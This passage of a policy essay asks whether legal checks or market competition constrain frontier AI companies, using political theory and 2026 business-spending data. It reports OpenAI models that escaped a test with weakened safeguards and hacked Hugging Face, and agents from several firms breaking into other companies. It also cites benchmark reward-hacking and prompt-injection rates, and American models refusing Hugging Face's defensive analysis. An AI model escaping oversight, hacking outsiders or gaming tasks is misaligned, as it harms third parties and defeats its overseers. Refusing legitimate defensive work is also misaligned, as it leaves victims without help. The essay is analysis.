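# Enforceable Checks and Market Competition as Constraints on Powerful AI Companies

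## Two ways to constrain a powerful AI company

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Most people affected by these companies' decisions cannot vote on them or negotiate over them. Users can accept the terms of service or go without, but someone whose friend has typed their medical history into a chatbot does not have that choice.

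Two kinds of constraint might hold back a powerful AI company. One is law that others can use against it through a court, a regulator or a legislative committee. The other is competition, which lets dissatisfied customers switch to another provider.

### Power and market power

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes defined A as exercising power over B "when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests" (quoted in *Lukes on power*, 2010). Power in this sense is an ability that a company can have without using it.

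The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines power more broadly in *Automatic Authorities*, counting good effects as well as bad ones. On his account, A has power over B when A can significantly affect B's interests, options, beliefs and desires, and B cannot do the same to A. Lazar measures power by its degree (how much A can do to B), its scope (how much of B's life A can reach) and its concentration (how many people one A can reach). Small effects add up across many people, so a company that could nudge each voter by a fraction of a percent would have a great deal of power over a close election, even with almost none over any single voter.

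The two definitions give different answers about a company that treats everyone well. On Lukes's definition, it exercises no power over them. Lazar thinks an objection remains, because the people affected still live on terms that someone else sets. He adds that the change of leadership at Twitter in 2022 showed how easily a platform's intentions change when its owner does. That seems right, and it is a reason to want the constraint in place before anyone needs it.

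Lukes also distinguished three ways of using power. The powerful can win an open dispute, keep an issue off the agenda, or shape what people want so that no dispute arises. The third is a problem for every constraint that depends on victims objecting, since they may not know there is anything to object to.

Companies, their leaders, and governments all hold this kind of power through AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple controlled the Bluetooth protocol that contact-tracing apps needed, and they chose a decentralized design that could not feed data to health authorities' manual tracing. Lazar objects that two companies made this choice for everyone, but leaves open whether they balanced privacy and public health correctly. Company leaders also hold power individually, because one executive can order a change that reaches billions of people. Governments hold power both when they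 buy AI systems and when they direct what a company's models do. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns of agencies automating decisions in ways that weaken reason-giving and the right of appeal. Buying AI systems also gives the seller some public power. Courts in several American jurisdictions consulted COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. This gave the chief executive of the company behind it an influence over bail decisions that, as Lazar notes, no individual could previously have had without going through legislatures or courts.

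Market power is narrower. It is a firm's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing much business. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1992 Merger Guidelines*, which later versions have replaced, define it for a seller as "the ability profitably to maintain prices above competitive levels" for a significant time. To decide which products belong to one market under the guidelines, an analyst imagines that a single firm sells every product in some group and raises its prices by, say, 5 percent. If the increase would lose money because too many buyers would go elsewhere, the group is too narrow, and the analyst adds the next-best substitute and repeats the test. The test depends only on how buyers would respond, so it leaves out people who never buy the product, however badly the seller treats them.

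A firm can have little market power and still do a lot of damage. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from several AI companies hacked into other firms, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Those AI companies compete hard with one another, but a business cannot remove somebody else's agent from its network by canceling its own chatbot subscription. Harm to people who are not the provider's customers is called external harm.

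American energy utilities are the opposite case. Governments have traditionally regarded them as natural monopolies, meaning that one supplier can serve an area more cheaply than several could. The legal text *Single Firm Conduct* explains that each utility got the exclusive right to serve a territory, along with oversight by a state commission. Households cannot switch supplier, but the utility has to answer to the commission.

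### Madison's offices and Hirschman's customers

The best-known argument for setting one power against another is about governments. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison defended the proposed US Constitution to the people of New York. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but internal evidence points to Madison.) Madison argued that written rules do not keep the branches of a government within their powers, so the people who run each branch need the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. A veto is one such means, and the motive is the office-holder's own ambition. Madison added that the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and that they should not depend on another branch for their pay.

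A judge who can order a company to produce its records, and whose salary does not come from the company, easily meets those conditions. A government department that relies on the company's model for its daily work is in a weaker position, because it may hesitate to use its legal powers even if it has all the powers it needs.

Madison claims in the essay that the policy of using "opposite and rival interests" to make up for a lack of better motives can be traced through human affairs, "private as well as public". A defender of market competition can fairly cite that passage, because rival AI companies have an excellent motive to expose each other's failings. However, they lack the means to stop each other. Google can advertise against OpenAI and hire away its engineers, but it cannot veto the release of an OpenAI model. Regulators often have ample means to constrain a company, but their officials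 stand to gain little personally from using them.

In the same essay, Madison called "dependence on the people" the primary control on a government and the separation of powers an auxiliary one. An AI company has no electorate, so it has to be constrained entirely by auxiliary controls. Madison also feared that a majority with a common interest would oppress a minority, and a company's customers can be such a majority. If ten million users enjoy a feature that injures fifty thousand people who don't use it, the company's sales still go up.

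*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is about what people do when a firm, organization or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit takes little effort and needs nobody's agreement, but managers learn from falling revenue only that something is wrong. They can learn the reason from complaints, but complaining takes time and works only if someone with influence listens. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives their complaints a chance to work.

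Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railway kept serving its customers badly even though trucks competed with it. The shippers who cared most had switched to trucks and stopped complaining to the railway, and its managers could tolerate the lost revenue because public money covered the deficit. An AI company whose investors will cover years of losses could be in a similar position. Hirschman also saw that competition can fail when all the rivals share a fault. Unhappy customers can keep switching among them, so each company gains about as many as it loses and none has a reason to fix the fault.

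Market competition is the pressure a provider faces because its customers can leave for a rival, which Hirschman calls exit. An enforceable check is a constraint with legal force that someone other than the constrained party can set in motion. In Hirschman's terms, it is voice that the company has to answer. A single person with a grievance can file a claim with a court or petition a regulator, but a market has no office to receive the complaint. As *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out, a market coordinates many people's behavior but cannot itself make a decision or bear responsibility for one.

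A company's voluntary pledge is neither kind of constraint, because the company writes it, interprets it and can drop it. The same would be true of the White House accord that six technology executives signed in September 2026, for which NDTV Profit found no penalties or enforcement mechanism. A pledge becomes an enforceable check only when a contract or statute lets an outsider hold the company to it.

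### Five questions for any constraint

Labels such as "oversight" and "accountability" cover strong arrangements and weak ones alike. Five questions separate them better:

1. Who can trigger it? The answer may be anyone at all, only people with a particular injury, or a single official.
2. What information can it force out? Much of what an AI company does is invisible from outside, and people cannot act on what they do not know.
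3. What can it compel? A constraint might produce bad publicity, a payment, or an order to change conduct.
4. Can the constrained party decline? Some constraints bind a company whatever it wants, and others only put a price on ignoring them.
5. Whom does it protect? Customers are one group, and the people who suffer external harm are another.

In a hypothetical case, a company promises that conversations with its chatbot stay private. It then uses them to build profiles showing who is pregnant, in debt or looking for a divorce lawyer, and sells these to advertisers. One subscriber, Ana, has been asking the chatbot how to help her brother stop drinking. Her brother has never used the chatbot.

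Suppose first that customers respond by leaving. Any subscriber can do this today, without a lawyer. But canceling doesn't give subscribers access to the company's records, so they have to learn about the sales some other way, perhaps from a reporter or a disgruntled employee. Canceling also doesn't compel the company to do anything. If a subscription costs $240 a year and the profiles bring in another $30 per subscriber, the company's revenue stays above its old level until one subscriber in nine has left, and serving fewer people also costs less. The company can therefore decide to keep selling the profiles. Some subscribers will stay because of the switching cost, which is the money, time or data a customer loses by moving. Here it might be two years of saved conversations. Ana's brother is protected only if other people's departures change the company's mind.

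Now suppose that Ana sues. Getting started is harder, because she needs a cause of action, a legal rule that entitles her to sue over this wrong. In a US federal court she also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. The company will contest both, and it may point to a clause in its terms that sends disputes to private arbitration. If the case survives, her lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, so she does not have to wait for a leak. If she wins, the judge can order the company to pay damages, or to stop the sales and delete the profiles. The company can delay, appeal or settle, but if it ignores the suit, the court can rule against it.

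The company will probably argue that Ana agreed to its terms. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) considers the general form of this argument, that a private company's authority over people may rest on their consent to its terms and conditions, so that it has to meet only the standards it wrote into them. Even if this argument works against Ana, it doesn't work against her brother, who agreed to nothing. He may have trouble finding a cause of action of his own, but an order to delete the profiles would still help him and other people who never heard of the case.

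The lawsuit does better than exit on most of the five questions but much worse on speed and ease of use. Both share a weakness, which is that they usually begin after the damage. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, make the same criticism of American law on automated decisions, where people often have no real way to refuse the system and gain rights only once it has harmed them.

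Their account of European law also complicates the fourth question. Meta rebuilt its data handling to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and Mei and Broyde attribute this to cost. Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe, and regulators there have fined it more than €2.5 billion under that law, including €1.2 billion in one decision in May 2023. On this view, a company will treat a fine as a price and pay it if breaking the rule earns more. A court order to stop is harder to treat that way, since penalties for defying it can grow until the company obeys.

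### Law that protects competition

Exit is useful only if people have an alternative, and the law can help keep alternatives available. Antitrust law forbids monopolization, anticompetitive mergers and agreements that restrain trade. It is an enforceable check meant to preserve market competition. The oldest federal antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, outlaws contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", but the Supreme Court reads this to cover only unreasonable restraints, according to the guide from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law.

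Antitrust law intervenes fairly late. Being a monopolist is not an offense, but a monopolist breaks the law when it acts unfairly to exploit, maintain or enhance its position, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law*. The U.S. Department of Justice observes that a modest degree of market power is common and does not justify intervention. Monopoly power, which the Supreme Court has defined as "the power to control prices or exclude competition", requires considerably more.

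Its aim is also limited. In the FTC's description, competition among many firms keeps any one of them from having "undue influence on the workings of the market", which doesn't cover influence over an election or a bail hearing. A private plaintiff who alleges monopolization must also show an "antitrust injury", one that results from the anticompetitive conduct itself, so Ana's brother would have no claim under antitrust law.

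Competition can help the enforcers in return. Rivals notice misconduct that officials miss, and they have the money to bring complaints. A government that can buy comparable models from three suppliers can also take one of them to court and still buy from the others, which gives it something close to the independence that Madison wanted for each branch.

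## How customers and rival providers discipline an AI company

### The arithmetic of leaving

When a chatbot provider sells the personal details of a subscriber like Ana, it loses her business only if she notices the practice, finds a rival that does not do the same, and decides that the harm to her outweighs the expense and effort of switching and anything she would miss about her current provider.

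A customer leaves if the harm her provider does her is greater than the cost of switching plus the extra value she places on its product over the rival's, all in dollars over the time she expects to stay. If moving her saved work would cost her $40 in effort, and the present product is worth $30 more to her than the rival's, the provider can do her up to $70 of harm and still keep her.

The provider does a calculation too. Say it earns a margin of $200 a year on each of 1,000 customers, $200,000 in all, and the practice adds $10 per customer. If 47 customers leave, the other 953 bring in $210 each, which makes $200,130, and the company is slightly ahead. If 48 leave, it makes $199,920 and is slightly behind. With a margin of m and a gain of g, the practice pays as long as the share of customers who leave stays below g/(m + g). Here that is 10/210, or about 4.8 percent. (The figure of one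 subscriber in nine in Ana's case came from the same formula.)

A small abuse can stay profitable even if losing one customer in twenty would make it unprofitable, because customers leave only if they notice the practice, find a rival without it, and think it worth moving. If 30 percent of customers notice, half of those find such a rival, and a quarter of those think it worth moving, then 3.75 percent leave and the practice continues. If 40 percent notice, 5 percent leave and the company loses money on it. In this example, a reporter who tells another 10 percent of customers about the practice changes the company's decision.

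Price competition gives customers more reasons to leave, but it also thins margins, so the company loses less from each departure. At a margin of $40, the same $10 practice is profitable until a fifth of customers have left. With free users who bring in no other money, it is profitable as long as anybody stays, unless the company hopes to turn them into subscribers. An abuse that brings in money only once is riskier. If the company expects to keep each customer for three years, a single gain of $10 is worthwhile only if fewer than 1.6 percent leave.

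### When nobody leaves

Sometimes the share of customers who leave stays near zero however serious the harm is.

One reason customers may not leave an AI company over careless testing is that they have not heard about it. Months before OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. *The New York Times* made this public on September 29. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), a blog post by a prominent critic of the company, quotes the newspaper's summary. Until the report came out, even customers who cared a great deal about careful testing could not have cancelled over the warning, because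 they did not know about it.

When the harm falls on people outside the customer base, h is zero for each customer who doesn't care about them. Many customers care, but often not enough to switch providers. Suppose ten million subscribers would each pay $2 a year to stop a practice that injures strangers. Together they would pay $20 million a year, but none of them leaves, because $2 doesn't make up for the trouble of switching.

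Leaving a provider also achieves nothing when every rival follows the same practice. Hirschman described how customers circulate among equally bad firms. A provider that drops the $10 practice while its rivals keep it earns $200 per customer instead of $210, so it needs 5 percent more customers to earn as much as before. It may get them if customers can tell that it has stopped. If they can't, a rival can make the same promise, continue the practice and keep earning the extra $10.

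### The market at the end of 2026

Some of the best evidence on how customers move between AI providers comes from Ramp, an American company that handles corporate cards and invoices and can therefore see which providers its clients pay. Its sample covers more than 70,000 US businesses. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), by Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian, reports that 44.8 percent of them paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI in October 2026. SpaceXAI, as the maker of Grok is now called, had 6.3 percent, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Overall, 56.8 percent of the businesses paid for some AI product, so many must have paid more than one provider.

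Google's share on this measure was only 6.2 percent in July, according to IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Ramp figures. Its true share is probably higher, because many companies get its Gemini models free with Google Workspace, its office software, as Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* points out.

Many of Ramp's clients are technology companies, and the sample leans toward smaller firms, so it is not typical of American businesses. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now publishes the Ramp series, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September. But a Census Bureau survey updated in August found that only 22 percent of firms used AI at all, according to Inc. Russia (2026). The Ramp figures are therefore better evidence of how firms choose among providers than of how many firms use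 AI.

Revenue is harder to compare. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's income scaled up to a full year) had passed $25 billion by March 2026, with Anthropic narrowing the gap. It also cites a February report that Google's yearly revenue had passed $400 billion, most of it unrelated to selling AI models. A company with that much other income can absorb customer losses that would worry a startup. By October, growth had slowed for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses on Ramp spent 2.1 percent more on OpenAI's models than in September and 0.5 percent more on Anthropic's.

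Much of the power to punish a provider rests with a few buyers. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses bring in 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn. If the businesses in that 1 percent spend roughly equal amounts, a group of them amounting to 6 in every 10,000 businesses could take away 4.8 percent of revenue by leaving. These heavy spenders are largely technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital, and there is no particular reason to think they share the general public's concerns.

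These buyers do react to price. Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Inc. Russia reports that the average price of a million tokens in Ramp's data fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September, and Kharazian reports a further 21 percent drop in the month before his November update. The average fell partly because customers chose cheaper models, but OpenAI and Anthropic also announced a series of price cuts.

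Anthropic's pricing power proved limited with Fable 5, its most capable model on general sale that summer. Fable 5 cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After a month, it made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. Kharazian had already argued that Anthropic has an incentive to steer customers toward expensive models when cheaper ones would do, as Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported, but most buyers didn't choose Fable 5. Every step of the exit model works here because buyers can see the price, they pay it themselves, and a rival charges a different one.

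Businesses can also switch AI providers easily. Among customers of Anthropic or OpenAI, 52 percent used both in spring 2026, and 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). The heaviest users tend to buy from several providers, and Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) reports no vendor lock-in among them. A firm with accounts at two providers can punish one by sending more of its work to the other without canceling its account, so the punished provider will still count it as a customer.

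Some firms have started making it easier to switch AI providers. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled them for all users. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* quotes security specialists who then advised companies to build systems in which one model can replace another. An executive at GuidePoint Security said that many more clients were now planning for this. They were worried about losing access, but the same preparation would also let them leave a provider over misconduct.

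Individual users have little money at stake, and many pay nothing. Years of saved conversations, habit, and whatever assistant came with their phone or office software hold them in place. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and in May Axios described OpenAI as still a giant consumer brand, even after Anthropic had passed it among businesses. The Centre for European Reform's *Big tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI*, written when the market was much younger, cited the iPhone and Android as a warning, because consumers rarely switch between the two and their market shares hardly move. It advised regulating so that customers can easily switch between AI services.

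### Two readings of the market

Many economists and lawyers expected this market to end up with one or two sellers. They saw AI as a natural monopoly, like an energy utility, in which splitting an output Q between two firms raises the total cost: C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where Q = Q1 + Q2. Training a leading model is expensive, but answering one more question costs very little, so the average cost per question falls as a company gains users. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania added that an early leader collects more data from its users, which improves the model and attracts more users.

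In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a 2023 Brookings working paper, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly. They therefore expected customers to have little disciplining power, and wanted regulators to set quality standards for those models, including safety and privacy. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined the whole supply chain and identified four places where large technology firms could squeeze rivals: computing power, data, access to models and the channels through which products reach customers. Corrigan thought the industry seemed "poised to become less competitive over time".

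Corrigan also warned of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers build nearly identical products with the same weaknesses. That would be an example of the case Hirschman described, in which rivals share the same fault.

Goldstein and Salib, writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, think the monopoly argument is out of date. They accept that a training run is expensive, but argue that the cost should be judged against the size of the market. On their rough figures, a company might spend $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it, and take in more than $10 billion. A market like that can support several firms.

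Their second argument is that followers catch up cheaply. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves about every eight months. Capability also grows slowly with computing power, so a company can spend far less than the leader and end up only a little behind. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. About a year and a half later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib concede that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the cheap run possible, but reply that OpenAI's does too.

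They also doubt that user data locks in a leader. Since late 2024, companies have improved their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a simulated environment and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This makes engineers who can build good environments the scarce resource. They point out that Google had the key invention, the money and the computers in 2017, yet two startups overtook it.

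Prices and market shares since the essay appeared mostly support Goldstein and Salib. SpaceXAI doubled its share of Ramp's businesses in four months, and Kharazian expects a three-way race to put more pressure on prices. But their argument depends on a model six months behind being a real alternative, and buyers have been slow to treat it as one. In June 2026, 5.8 percent of AI-spending businesses used platforms that offer open models, which anyone can download and run. Of those businesses, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). In October, the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 69.5 percent of spending.

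Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase run some of their live services on Chinese open models that cost 60 to 90 percent less, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. So a buyer has dozens of alternatives for routine work, but perhaps only two or three for the hardest work. Two providers are enough to let a customer leave one, as long as the other doesn't have the same fault.

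### David Sacks's claim

In September 2026, the investor David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own if they thought their models were dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Sacks answered that neither company needed a new law to slow down. "The market already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorized ways," he wrote in a post that Townhall (2026) printed in full. He added that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it was good business to give up some raw power for reliability.

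If Sacks is right, customers should have moved away from OpenAI after July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had got into its systems. Several days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models, which had escaped from an internal test in which it had lowered their safeguards. No OpenAI employee had directed the models, and for several days none knew about the intrusion, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). OpenAI later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks (*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*).

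The table shows the share of businesses on Ramp that paid each provider. The September figures, and SpaceXAI's for June, come from subtracting the following month's reported change from that month's share.

| Month (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | 3.1% |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| September | 40.6% | 43.7% | 4.1% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 6.3% |

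OpenAI's share went up. July is a poor test because the company admitted its part only in the second half of the month, but the autumn figures show no mass departure of customers either. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was winning back business customers and growing faster than Anthropic. Kharazian attributed this to the appeal of OpenAI's latest products to developers. The share figures could still hide a milder punishment, because a firm that moved half its work elsewhere would count as an OpenAI customer in every row. But OpenAI's token revenue from these businesses was still growing in October, and faster than Anthropic's.

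Anthropic, which had not broken into Hugging Face, had more ordinary troubles that summer. Kharazian blamed weak demand for Fable on its cost and its strict data-storage terms, after Anthropic told users it would keep their data for 30 days. A government order also took the model off the market for a time, so it is hard to say how much each factor mattered. Still, buyers seem to have reacted more to a price and data policy that affected them than to an attack on another company.

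Customers may have been behaving sensibly. OpenAI says an internal research model, which customers could not buy, was mainly responsible. A company using GPT-5.6 Sol to write software would learn something from the incident about how carefully OpenAI tests its models, but not much about whether its own software would work. Sacks could be right that buyers dislike unpredictable products but wrong that they punish a provider for an accident in its internal research.

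Most of those who would have punished OpenAI if they could were not its customers. By late September, the company had notified "dozens of third parties" that its models might have bypassed their security controls or disrupted their services. Some of the websites involved belonged to governments, universities and public agencies, according to posts that Marcus (2026) collects in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*.

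Lupa.cz's *AI agenti OpenAI "utekli" z testovacího prostředí a hackli službu Hugging Face* reports that when OpenAI admitted the attack, it promised to tighten security in its test environment, strengthen the safeguards in its models and give Hugging Face access to its newest models for defense. OpenAI made these promises without waiting for an order from a regulator, but it is hard to credit customers with them, since customers had had no time to leave. Hugging Face's automatic defenses detected the attack and the company made it public, but a smaller victim might never have noticed it.

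Rivals also responded, though mostly not by competing on safety. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, formed an alliance with 36 other companies to share open security tools, without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When Hugging Face had tried to analyze the attack, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its request, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, instead. Competition helped the victim because it could switch to another model. However, the American companies lost this work because their models were too cautious, which is not the kind of punishment Sacks meant.

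The Grok case is harder to reconcile with Sacks's claim. In early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people. The images harmed the people pictured, who were not necessarily customers. Customers who requested such images got what they wanted, which gave them a reason to stay.

The scandal over xAI's image feature did not put off business buyers for long, if at all. In July, xAI's share of businesses on Ramp grew faster than in any month since July 2025, and by October it had doubled from its June level. Growth was slower in the first half of 2026, so the scandal may have cost xAI some customers then, but that effect cannot be separated from other influences on sales in the monthly figures. Kharazian credits the later rise to a good coding product, a popular consumer agent and ample computing power. A software team that buys a coding tool has no contact with the image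 feature. There is no sign in these sales figures that business customers pushed xAI to change anything.

Customers have left an AI company, or at least threatened to, over a matter of principle. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude passed ChatGPT in Apple's App Store while users boycotted OpenAI over a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Few of the boycotters can have expected the contract to harm them personally. But news outlets were covering the dispute widely and a comparable app was free to download, so even a modest concern for other people was enough to make them act.

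How much the boycott hurt OpenAI is less clear. App Store rankings reflect new downloads, and a person can download Claude without canceling ChatGPT. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in adoption among businesses on Ramp for the first time, by 34.4 percent to 32.3 percent under the method Ramp then used, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. The timing fits a boycott, but Anthropic had already quadrupled its business adoption over the previous year. Ramp's explanation is that Anthropic won over engineers early and then spread through their companies. Anthropic was also winning about 70 percent of first-time buyers when the two competed directly. In May, Axios noted that OpenAI had said it was on pace to earn more than Anthropic in 2026.

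Sacks also makes his claim harder to support by calling OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly at the frontier. NDTV Profit reported that agents from several AI companies had hacked into other firms that year. A customer who left OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident might not find a provider with a clean record. Sacks mentions the companies' "massive product-liability exposure", but that threat comes from courts, not customers.

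### Whether buyers can compare safety

Better information might help customers discipline AI companies. Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026, to provide some. The tracker publishes results on 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with Nvidia. Gray Swan (2026) notes that AI companies keep most of their own test data private. The company pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings, although it also sells private evaluations to AI companies. Nvidia's models did badly on several of the tests, so the partnership doesn't seem to have earned them much favorable treatment.

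One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated at a rate of 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. Even the best rates are too high given Gray Swan's own target of "very close to 0%", which TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports. If these rates held in ordinary work, an agent with 50 chances to cheat in a day would cheat about twice at 4.1 percent and about 25 times at 50.9 percent.

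Sacks could point out that the companies with the most business customers also have the lowest cheating rates, with OpenAI and Anthropic models taking the top seven places. These companies may have worked to reduce cheating because buyers wanted it, but fear of lawsuits and the summer's embarrassment would explain that work equally well.

Benchmarks can differ on whether a cautious buyer should prefer OpenAI or Anthropic. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives Claude Opus 5.5 an 11 percent chance of cheating and the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, a 39 percent chance. Any OpenAI model on that list must therefore have scored 39 percent or worse, but Gray Swan ranked four OpenAI models ahead of all others. The two benchmarks use different tasks and probably different versions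 of the models. Grok and Gemini models cheat a lot on both, with CheatBench scores of 78 and 75 percent.

Rankings also change with the risk. Google did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the AI system reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised two of its Gemini 4 models 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A bank that lets an agent read incoming email has good reason to care about these results, because its own data is at risk. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. That finding matters far more to the public than to the bank, which would be no safer from such weapons if it changed suppliers.

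Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". It is too early to know whether it will, because the tracker came out in December and Ramp's latest figures are for October. The earlier signs are not encouraging. Kharazian attributes shifts between providers to price, coding ability, new releases and data terms, and SpaceXAI had its best month while Grok was near the bottom of CheatBench.

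Buyers who notice a model cheating may also have an easier option than switching providers. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit a model's cheating. When this works, the buyer gets more honest work from its own agents, while the provider keeps the account and sells the same model to everyone else.

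## Whether several rivals can stop one from dominating

Rival AI companies might constrain each other even if no customer switches between them. This idea comes from the balance of power in international politics. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the others, they have a reason to arm themselves and ally against it. On this view, having four or five strong AI companies is safer than having one, because a company that tried to put itself beyond anyone's control would face others with similar technology.

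The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. European states combined against Napoleon, but the Chinese state of Qin conquered its six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BCE, after years of bribing and threatening them out of their alliances. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little, Kaufman and colleagues, 2007) studied eight international systems over more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency toward balance.

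### What rivals can do

AI companies employ people who know what misconduct at a rival would look like. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, including some unflattering ones. Rivals also give dissenting employees another place to work. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic that month. Someone in Leike's position would have more to lose by speaking out if only one company did this kind of work.

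Rivals can also supply defenses, as a Chinese model did for Hugging Face when American models refused. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that people will be able to counter hostile drones, cyberattacks and propaganda only with rival AI that is "comparably smart and numerous". He is writing mainly about states, but the same reasoning applies to a company.

Developers can't withdraw an open model after publishing it, and no company can cut off a user who has a copy. If the leading company refused to serve its critics, they could still use the best open model. However, running many copies takes a lot of chips, so an open model gives a small organization the skills the leader's models had some months ago, but not the ability to run as many copies. The supply of new open models also depends on companies continuing to publish them.

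Publishing capable models helps attackers as well. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's Mythos model, predicts that other leading companies and eventually open models will match Mythos's hacking abilities, and that this would shrink the number of people needed to cause serious political disruption. Whether spreading a capability makes people safer therefore depends on whether defending is easier than attacking. Amodei thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up in computer security, but much less in biology, because a disease spreads quickly while vaccines and treatments have to reach large numbers of people. A second company with the same knowledge of pathogens would do little to protect anyone from the first.

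In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, likes the idea of many competing AIs but doubts that it would last. He draws on his experience with Ethereum, which thousands of computers run jointly. A bug in one program could disrupt the whole network if most of the computers used that program, so Ethereum's supporters pressed operators to use a variety of programs. The share of the most popular one, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, but Buterin stresses that this took deliberate, coordinated effort. He expects AI to be harder to keep in balance, because a system that can improve itself may pull ahead quickly, and once AIs are more powerful than people, nobody will be able to restore the balance. He proposes instead to speed up technologies that favor defenders, such as better computer security and protection against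 pandemics.

Rivals can stop a company from dominating only if they are comparably capable, independent of it, and willing to oppose it.

### The arithmetic of a lead

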